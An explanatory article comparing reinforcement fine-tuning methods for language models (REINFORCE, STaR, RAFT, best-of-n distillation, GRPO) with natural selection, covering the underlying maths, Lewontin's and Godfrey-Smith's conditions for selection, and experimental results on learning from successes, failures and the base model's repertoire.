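# Reinforcement fine-tuning as selection on a model's own outputs

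## What selection is, and what is trained in a language model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from its own answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make models more helpful in conversation and better at mathematics and programming, where a machine can often check the result. The various methods (REINFORCE, expert iteration, STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, best-of-n distillation) all generate variants and then favour some over others. Natural selection fits the same rough description, and people who write about AI often borrow terms from biology to describe training, including in arguments about which dangerous traits it might favour. How well the comparison holds depends on what varies,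 what gets scored, and what lasts.

### A distribution over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

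Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network turns text into probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Responses can run to thousands of tokens, and the product becomes extremely small, so practitioners work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. For the three-token response it is about −3.9.

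To write a response, the computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the text. Because of this process, called sampling, the same weights can produce a right answer to a question one time and a wrong answer the next.

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. One sampled response is called a rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts a single prompt and its completion as a complete episode, whereas an episode in older problems in the field would be a long chain of states and actions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) instead treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, with a reward of zero everywhere except at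 the last token. Because that setup doesn't discount later rewards, every token is credited with the same final reward. Both descriptions therefore give the response a single score, which covers its good steps and its wasted ones alike.

In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers may then add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists this as an optional step before any training with rewards. Here, the base model is the model as it stands when reinforcement fine-tuning begins, with or without that step, though many authors use the term only for the purely pretrained model. Starting from a base model is unusual in reinforcement learning, where the policy often starts out random and has to discover everything. *Fine-Tuning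 Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early instance of the method, set the policy equal to an existing language model and trained it from there, so the policy could already write when reinforcement began.

The reward is the number that the grader gives to a rollout. In that 2019 work, people picked the best of four responses to the same input, a second network (the reward model) learned to predict their choices, and the policy then trained against the second network's scores. For a mathematics problem a short program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) locates the difference from ordinary fine-tuning here: ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers that somebody prepared in advance, while reinforcement gives feedback on the answer the model itself produced. In its simplest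 form, the quantity to maximise is the average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

As long as the grader stays fixed, $r(x,y)$ doesn't depend on the weights, so training can raise $J$ only by shifting probability from worse responses to better ones. This can be thought of as selection because the inner sum has the same form as the mean fitness of a population, with probabilities in place of frequencies.

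### Three conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which biologists use to test whether a process counts as evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes.

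One of his examples uses molecules rather than organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, producing mutants whose copies carried the same mutations. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. In the presence of that chemical, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the mutant starts as one molecule in a thousand and growth continues unchecked, then after 41 minutes the original has doubled 10 times and the mutant 20.5 times, which makes the mutant about 59% of the total. Without the chemical, both types double every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant stays at one in a thousand. There is still variation and heredity, but no selection, because the two types no longer differ in fitness.

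Lewontin stresses that his principles don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or culture. So the lack of anything like a gene in a neural network doesn't rule out selection.

Godfrey-Smith (2007) refines these conditions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. Heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals drawn at random from the two generations. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random, and he sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection. The comparison with training therefore doesn't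 fail just because engineers wrote the grader or because a language model's guesses are far from random.

Another of Godfrey-Smith's cases complicates the comparison. In a population of two types, disease kills one type faster than the other, which changes their frequencies, but nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith largely sides with those who say that such culling is part of natural selection but isn't enough by itself. A program that samples a hundred answers and discards the ninety wrong ones has only culled them. Whether the process amounts to more than culling depends on what happens to the remaining ten.

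### Learning as selection, before language models

Psychologists compared learning with selection long before language models existed. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, formulated the law of effect: of the several responses an animal makes to a situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation and so more likely to recur, while those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. He wrote that the response which relieves a difficulty "is selected". In his account, a long delay greatly weakened this effect. If a button opened the door of a cat's box after one second, he expected the cat to learn the trick fast, but if the door took five hundred seconds to open, the cat would almost certainly never learn it. In the undiscounted setup above, delay does not reduce credit, so the first token of a language model's rollout gets exactly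 as much as the last.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) divided the theory of learning into two parts, in the same way as evolutionary theory. One set of principles describes where behaviour comes from before any reinforcement, and another describes how reinforcement selectively eliminates some of it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner made the strongest claim, arguing in *Selection by Consequences* (1981) that natural selection, the shaping of an individual's behaviour and the evolution of cultures all work by one causal principle, which exists "only in living things, or in machines made by living things". Reinforcement fine-tuning seems to be a candidate for this kind of selection in machines.

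Not everyone accepted this. In *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value*, Borgstede traces the criticism from the commentaries on a 1984 reprint of Skinner's article to recent work by Burgos. Burgos argues that the shared principle is unnecessary, because natural selection produced animals' learning mechanisms and that is enough to connect learning with evolution. Even if this holds for animals, it doesn't apply to language models, whose learning rule was written by engineers and has no evolutionary history. For them, the comparison has to rest on structure alone.

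*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) is a recent attempt to state the structure of selection exactly. The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary theory that splits the change in an average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. Its usual form requires separate sets of parents and offspring, with each offspring tied to exactly one parent. Borgstede notes that in learning it is "by no means clear" what the members of these sets should be. For example, when a pigeon pecks a key today, it is unclear which of yesterday's pecks was the parent. Borgstede therefore lets membership and parentage come in degrees. Earlier acts count as parents, recent ones more than old ones, and each is tied to the present act in proportion to the reinforcement it received, with some spillover to similar acts. With this change, the same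 equation covers genes, culture and reinforcement.

Selection in this broad sense also includes evaporation, which Borgstede accepts as a genuine case. The fastest particles leave the liquid, so the average energy of the rest falls. If that counts as selection, reinforcement fine-tuning easily does too, but calling it selection is then not very informative. Water particles don't have offspring, and nothing accumulates over generations. The more interesting comparison is with the more demanding process that Lewontin described. It raises the question about parents again in another form, because we have to say what the population consists of.

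### Two things that "population" can mean

In discussions of training, "population" can refer to the set of possible responses to a prompt, with the probability $\pi(y|x)$ as the frequency of response $y$. It can also refer to a set of alternative weight settings, each a complete model with its own policy. Lewontin's conditions can apply at more than one level (he notes that they still describe a possible process if "population" replaces "individual"), but they have to hold at the level the claim is about. An easy mistake is to establish them for responses and then draw a conclusion about models.

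Suppose a base model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and gives the correct answer, 408, with probability 0.2, answers 398 with probability 0.5, and gives other numbers with probability 0.3. The developer samples rollouts, rewards the correct ones and updates the weights. After some rounds of this, the model answers 408 with probability 0.9. Among the responses, a rare variant has become common by displacing its rivals, including 398, which lost most of its share. The weight settings did not displace one another in this way, because there was only ever one setting at a time, which each update overwrote, and so there were no rival models to lose share.

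Selection can also act on a population of weight settings without acting on the responses of any single model. Suppose the developer makes a hundred copies of the weights, adds a little random noise to each, and has every copy always give its most probable answer. Twenty copies answer 408 and eighty answer 398. The developer deletes the eighty and makes five copies of each of the twenty, again adding a little noise. This population literally meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because its members vary, reproduce unequally and have offspring that resemble their parents. Yet each copy gives only one answer to the question, so the grader has no variety to select from within a single model's responses. Genetic algorithms train networks roughly like this, while the usual methods for language models resemble the earlier case.

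The psychological tradition contains the same ambiguity. Skinner's selection acts on one individual's repertoire, which corresponds to the set of responses. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) reviews theories in which a single brain contains a population of neural networks, and patterns of activity spread to neighbouring networks according to how good a solution they produced. Selection would then act among the things that generate behaviour. Hamidi and Deacon concede that such mechanisms are hypothetical in living brains, whereas a programmer can build one.

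Most responses in the population are never sampled. A biologist can in principle count bacteria, but a response with probability 0.001 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in ten rollouts, and until it is sampled it exists only as a disposition of the weights. A successful response also doesn't copy itself. If 408 appears more often next week, an algorithm has changed the weights, which aren't members of the population of responses. The process can therefore look very much like selection when responses are scored, but less like it when the weights are updated. The question is which parts of the training loop, from the first sampled answer to the altered weights, behave as selection.

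## How the generate-and-filter algorithms work

Reinforcement fine-tuning algorithms differ in how much each response counts when they update the network's weights, and in how long they use a batch of responses before the model writes new ones. How much a response counts is called its coefficient, which can be positive, zero or negative.

### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992, and many of the later methods are variations on it. It deals with a practical obstacle. Training should move the weights along the gradient of the average reward $J$, which is the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, but $J$ is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can list them all. For a single prompt the gradient is

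$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

because the reward doesn't depend on the weights. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the original function divided by the function itself, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, and therefore $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Putting this into the sum gives

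$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

This step, the log-derivative identity, turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself writes, and sampling can estimate an average. With $N$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ the estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

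which is essentially how Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, write Williams's estimator. Each training step adds a small multiple of $g$ to the weights. Nobody has to differentiate the grader, so it can be a short program or a person.

If the reward is 1 or 0, a wrong response has a coefficient of zero, so it adds nothing to the update. When the model answers 17 × 24, the update raises the log-probability of each sampled 408 and ignores any sampled 398. The answer 398 still becomes less probable, because the probabilities must sum to one.

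### Keeping the successes

Expert iteration came from board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a network to play Hex. The network proposed moves, a tree search looked ahead from them to find better ones, and the network learned to imitate the search. The improved network made the next search stronger. Expert iteration with language models usually replaces the tree search with drawing many samples and keeping the good ones.

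*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a loop of this kind to written reasoning. The developer needs questions and their final answers, but no worked solutions. Given a few examples in the prompt, the model writes a rationale (a chain of reasoning) and an answer for each question, and a program keeps the rationales that end in the right answer. In a second stage, called rationalization, the developer adds the correct answer as a hint to the prompt for each question the model got wrong, and the model writes a rationale that leads to that answer. Fine-tuning then uses both kinds of rationale, and the loop repeats. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states that each round of STaR retrains the original model rather than the latest one, and that the model writes only one response per question, choosing the most probable token at every step.

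STaR needs a model that already does better than chance. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, couldn't begin to improve this way, even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause a different problem, because a guess is right half the time, and when it is right, its rationale passes the filter even if the reasoning is bad.

Two methods from 2023 rely on more sampling. In RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the developer samples several responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the current model on the highest-scoring ones, and repeats. Many people call this procedure rejection-sampling fine-tuning. ReST (reinforced self-training) alternates between generating a large dataset and training on it several times, raising the quality threshold each time. This family of methods is still in use. Wang and colleagues include in it the rejection sampling used for Meta's Llama 2 and more recent industrial practice.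 They note that these methods need little infrastructure, because one program generates text, an ordinary fine-tuning program trains on it, and the two exchange weights only occasionally.

### When imitating successes equals REINFORCE

RAFT looks like a different kind of method from REINFORCE, since it involves no rewards once the filtering is over. For one training step, though, the two do the same thing. Suppose that $N_+$ of the $N$ rollouts on a prompt are correct. Ordinary imitation raises the average log-probability of the responses it trains on, so its gradient is

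$$h = \frac{1}{N_+} \sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

In REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards, the wrong responses drop out of the sum, which leaves

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) = \frac{N_+}{N}\, h$$

The REINFORCE step has the same direction as the fine-tuning step on the correct outputs, but its length is scaled by $N_+/N$, the observed success rate on the prompt. With 2 correct outputs out of 8, it is a quarter as long. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves this result.

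With many prompts, the factor can change the balance between them. Suppose the model solves prompt A in 6 of 8 attempts and prompt B in 1 of 8. If the developer pools the seven correct responses, A supplies six of them, and the result is still proportional to REINFORCE. If the developer keeps one correct response per prompt, A and B count equally, so hard problems get more weight than under REINFORCE.

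Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, derive a different gradient for RAFT, with an extra factor of one plus the log-probability, because they also differentiate the probabilities with which the model produced the samples. In ordinary practice the samples are fixed text by the time fine-tuning starts, so the extra factor doesn't arise.

The equivalence holds only if the responses come from the current policy. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients, and the visible difference is that supervised fine-tuning takes its responses from expert demonstrations, while the policy gradient takes them from the model. STaR's rationalizations fall in between, because the model wrote them with the answer as a hint and might almost never have written them without it. A second proof in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*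 covers mixtures of this general kind. It shows that imitating a mix of the model's own successes and successes from elsewhere amounts to REINFORCE plus an extra term for the outside material.

So it makes little difference to the comparison with natural selection whether a developer derives the update by calculus or discards the failures and trains on the rest. If the second procedure is selection, so is an on-policy REINFORCE step with 0/1 rewards.

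### Reusing a batch

The equivalence holds exactly for one step. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several steps on the same batch, or go through it several times. The first step changes the policy, so later steps use samples from an older version of the policy.

Wang and colleagues analyse what happens when the developer draws new rollouts only once every $S$ steps. With $S = 1$ this is REINFORCE. With a larger $S$, training moves the policy towards a fixed target, which is the old policy reweighted by reward:

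$$\tilde\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, r(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{old}}(y')\, r(y')}$$

This has the form of the replicator equation in discrete generations. With 0/1 rewards, the target gives wrong responses zero probability and keeps the relative proportions of the correct ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that moving all the way to such a target gives the largest improvement possible for a change of that size, measured by χ² divergence. The relative improvement then equals the divergence. If we treat a whole response as one action and the success rate is 0.1, both are (1 − 0.1)/0.1 = 9. At a success rate of 0.9, they are only 0.11, since there is little left to improve.

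Reuse can reduce the number of training steps needed. Wang and colleagues consider a choice among $K$ actions, where the best one starts with a very small probability $x$. Pure on-policy training first concentrates on the second-best action and then needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as $x^{-(K-1)}$. With a suitable amount of reuse, the number grows no faster than $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three actions and $x = 0.001$, ignoring constants, these bounds give a million steps without reuse and about 7,000 with it. An on-policy step changes an action's score in proportion to how often the policy already takes it, so a rare action's score barely changes. The reweighted target instead multiplies every action's probability by its reward relative to the average, however rare the action is. These results assume a simple table of actions and unlimited samples, and nobody knows how far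 they carry over to language models.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of problems, repeatedly imitating successes converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy had some chance of taking.

Developers who want to stay close to the true policy gradient instead multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a long-dominant method, also clips this ratio. With a 20% limit, once the probability of a token in a high-scoring response has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, further steps on the same batch stop raising it. Xiong and colleagues added both the ratio and the clipping to RAFT to make RAFT++, which beat plain RAFT. Adding only the ratio gave worse results than plain RAFT, presumably because a few very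 large ratios can dominate a step.

### Best-of-n and its distillation

Best-of-n sampling does not change the network's weights. The model generates $n$ responses, and a grader picks the best one to show the user. If each response is correct with probability $p$, all $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the success rate is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.1$ and $n = 8$, this is 57%.

Sampling eight responses takes eight times as much computation on every question. Best-of-$n$ distillation tries to avoid this by training the model to produce in one attempt the kind of response that best-of-$n$ would select. BOND, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, moves the policy towards the whole distribution of best-of-$n$ responses.

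We can work out how far the policy has to move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between the new distribution and the old one, in units of nats. Rank all responses by reward, and let $u$ be the share of the old policy's probability that lies on lower-ranked responses. For a single random response, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the density of $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so

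$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log(n u^{n-1})\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n$ = 8 that is 1.20 nats. This is an upper bound because ties between responses only make the divergence smaller. A grader that returns 1 or 0 produces almost only ties. With $p$ = 0.1, correct responses go from 10% to 57% of the total, a divergence of about 0.67 nats.

Full imitation of successes has a more extreme target than best-of-n. It would raise the share of correct responses from 10% to 100%, at a divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats. Best-of-8 still returns a wrong response when all eight samples fail. Best-of-n also can't multiply the probability of any response by more than $n$, so a correct answer with a probability of one in a million would rise to at most eight in a million under best-of-8.

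### Counting the failures

REINFORCE gives noisy estimates, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. A fixed baseline $b$ doesn't change the average gradient, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In any particular batch, though, it makes a visible difference. Suppose that 2 of 8 responses are correct. Filtering trains on those 2 alone. The average reward is 0.25, so if the developer subtracts it, the correct responses get a coefficient of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (Taking the average from the same eight samples shortens the expected gradient by an eighth, but doesn't turn it.)

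GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes one step further and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.433, and the coefficients become +1.73 and −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, but drops the second network that PPO uses to estimate the baseline. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a de facto standard for teaching language models to reason.

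| Rule | Each of 2 correct | Each of 6 wrong | Each response if all 8 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 or 0, no baseline (filtering) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward +1 or −1, no baseline | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward 1 or 0, minus the average | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer. If only 1 of 8 responses is correct, GRPO gives it +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If 7 of 8 are correct, the single failure gets −2.65 and each correct response gets +0.38.

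Negative coefficients are riskier when a batch stays in use for a long time. A response's log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely for a failed response. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) attributes the stability of methods that drop failures, such as STaR and ReST, to their avoiding this problem.

### How much the failures matter

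Xiong and colleagues tested whether the added complexity of PPO and GRPO improves on RAFT and RAFT++. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, on problems from a collection of about 860,000, with four responses per problem for RAFT and GRPO. They measured accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks (Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench). The Qwen model averaged 23.6% before training, 52.3% after RAFT, 52.5% after PPO, and 56.3% after GRPO. It reached 56.1% after RAFT++, which trains only on correct responses. The LLaMA model averaged 13.1% before training, 25.9% after RAFT, 26.9% after PPO, 27.6% after RAFT++, and 28.4% after GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first hundred rounds, and then GRPO overtook it.

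Most of the gap between 13% and 28% therefore comes from imitating successes. Xiong and colleagues also tested why GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE, which reached only 24.2% on the LLaMA model. They removed one kind of prompt at a time, and the largest gain came from dropping prompts on which every response was wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation added little. They conclude that GRPO works mainly because it ignores prompts with no correct responses.

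There are two reasons for caution about this explanation. First, their version of REINFORCE uses rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline, so when all four responses to a prompt are wrong, training lowers the probability of all four. With rewards of 1 and 0, such a prompt would have no effect, and dropping it would change nothing. Second, they also tried subtracting each prompt's average reward, which sets the coefficients on these prompts to zero too. This did not improve the reward, as it should have if ignoring prompts with only wrong responses were the whole explanation.

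Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went to the opposite extreme and trained on failures alone. They used the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark with eight responses each, and compared training on only the correct responses with training on only the wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt succeeds:

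| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

A model that never trains on a correct answer gets almost as good at MATH as one that trains with GRPO, and with 256 attempts it does better. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference there between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.)

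Suppose a model is about to write a number and gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 2 a probability of 0.2. It writes 6, which is wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the update lowers the score of 6 and raises the scores of 7 and 2 in proportion to their current probabilities, so the score of 7 rises one and a half times as much as that of 2. This is close to Godfrey-Smith's case of culling by disease, except that in a policy the remaining options always gain whatever probability the penalized one loses.

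Maximising the total probability of correct responses is the same objective as minimising the total probability of wrong ones, since the two totals add up to one. With unlimited fresh samples and a plain gradient step, training on successes and training on failures would therefore have identical gradients. The difference between them has to come from practical details, such as having only eight samples. Training on successes then raises the probability of the few correct responses that were sampled, at the expense of correct responses that weren't, while training on failures spreads the gain over every response the model didn't write.

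When Zhu and colleagues trained models on failures alone, performance declined after hundreds of steps. Adding successes at a tenth of their usual weight avoided this decline and matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size.

Carrino and colleagues provide a partial check on both studies. They tested altered versions of GRPO on three small models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, using 1,800 grade-school problems. When they set all negative coefficients to zero, the smallest model's average on five English mathematics benchmarks fell from 25.6% to 17.0%, below the 19.8% it had before training. With RAFT, the average was only 8.7%. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable. However, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 32.8% before training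 to 36.0% with RAFT and 37.3% with GRPO, a small gap much like the one Xiong and colleagues found. Carrino and colleagues' version of RAFT also keeps the top-ranked response to every prompt, even if all eight are wrong, and they give 0.1 points for correct formatting alone. A weak model may therefore have spent much of its training imitating correctly formatted wrong answers.

The same experiments suggest that the baseline does more than discard prompts where every response fails. Carrino and colleagues never give a negative reward, so even without a baseline those prompts can't lower the probability of any response. But REINFORCE on the raw rewards left the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 30.9%, while a version with GRPO's coefficients and no clipping reached 38.3%. That version did slightly better than GRPO itself, which seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues on the value of clipping.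 The likely reason is that clipping matters when a batch comes from an older policy, while this version's formula draws responses from the current policy, so the ratio that clipping limits is always one.

Zhu and colleagues trained successfully on failures, including those from prompts on which every response was wrong, while Xiong and colleagues found such prompts the most harmful. Differences between the starting models may explain the conflicting results. If a model solves 13% of its training problems on average, as the LLaMA model did on the benchmarks, then with four responses per problem, at least 57% of the problems will produce only failures. Making those failures less likely shifts probability to other responses the model might have written, which helps only if some of them are correct.

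## Where the variants come from: the base model's repertoire

How much reinforcement can improve a model depends on what the model could write beforehand. Biologists similarly ask whether a population that adapts to a new environment already contained the useful variants or gained them later by mutation.

### Standing variation

Standing variation is the set of variants that exist in a population before selection favours them. Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft Sweeps*, compared adaptation from such variants with adaptation from new mutations. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and chance usually eliminates it even if it is useful. By a standard approximation, a mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading. If the population already contains 50 copies when the environment changes, the chance that at least one of them spreads is $1 - 0.98^{50}$,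 or about 64%.

Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from Standing Genetic Variation*, add that the population doesn't have to wait for a mutation, and that an old variant may already have undergone selection in an earlier environment. Their examples include the stickleback, a small fish whose marine populations carry a rare gene variant for reduced armour. As sticklebacks colonised fresh water, that variant became common in one place after another.

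In reinforcement fine-tuning, the base model's distribution over responses plays the role of standing variation. The grader can reward a response only if the model writes it during training. With GRPO, a prompt has an effect only if at least one response succeeds and at least one fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$ for $G$ independent responses, each correct with probability $p$. With eight responses, it is 99% at $p = 0.5$ and 0.08% at $p = 0.0001$.

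The parallel is weaker for missing variants. A population of a million fish either contains a gene variant or doesn't, but a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability (although developers often exclude the least likely tokens when they sample). Nothing is strictly missing from the model's repertoire, so whether a behaviour counts as available depends on how many samples someone is willing to draw.

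### Counting what a model can reach

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct. If the responses are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as the success rate of best-of-n sampling. A behaviour with a probability of 0.0001 per response has a 0.16% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 9.7% chance in 1,024.

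Researchers don't know $p$, so they draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ responses would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 responses are correct, this formula estimates pass@5 at 78%. The simpler formula gives 67% with the observed success rate of 0.2, and its estimates are too low on average. Benchmark scores average these estimates over all problems.

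A training run samples far more responses in total than it does for any single prompt. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each step used 128 prompts with 8 responses each, or 1,024 rollouts. A habit with a probability of 0.0001 on every prompt would appear in about one step in ten, and about 46 times over 450 steps, even if training never made it more common. So a general habit, such as checking the arithmetic, gets many more chances to earn a reward than the solution to one particular problem.

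### Whether the samples are blind

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought* (1960) that every real gain in knowledge comes from producing variants without foresight and keeping those that work. He called variation "blind" when a trial doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, and a trial after a failure doesn't use the direction of the error. Blind variants don't have to be equally likely.

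A language model's samples depend on circumstances, since the model writes each response to fit the prompt. Correct responses are also much more likely than they would be if the variation were blind. In the earlier example, the base model answered 17 × 24 correctly with probability 0.2, while a uniform guess among the three-digit numbers would be right with probability 1/900. The samples come closer to satisfying Campbell's ban on corrections, because the rollouts in a batch are independent and none can correct another's mistakes. Within a single rollout, though, a model can find a mistake and change course.

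Campbell expected real searches to start from existing knowledge. He held that any such shortcut embodies knowledge gained through earlier blind variation, and that some blind search remains inside it. Language models fit the claim about remaining blind search well, because once the network has produced its probabilities, a random number generator chooses among the options without access to the answer. They fit the claim about earlier blind variation badly, because pretraining moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, which is the kind of correction Campbell excluded. The people who wrote the training text may have found their knowledge by trial and error, but that blind variation took place outside the model.

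Informed sampling is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's conditions, but it affects how much of the result can be attributed to selection. If a model already solves a problem one time in five, most of the search for the solution happened before any grader scored it.

### Base models against trained models

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether reinforcement adds anything to the repertoire. They compared models before and after training in mathematics (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), programming (7 and 14 billion) and problems with images (7 billion). They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on the hardest problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was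 about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

Longer training widened the difference. In the 450-step run, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt success rate on its training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its success rate with 256 attempts fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models could. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

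Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make sampling more efficient without adding new patterns of reasoning, but some of their results are less clear-cut. They trained the same Qwen model with six different algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem, all six versions beat the base model's 96.2% on MATH500 by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Three also scored slightly higher than the base model on unseen problems from the same source as the training problems. Each point on MATH500 is only five problems, so these differences are weak evidence that training expands the repertoire, but they do count against a general rule that it shrinks.

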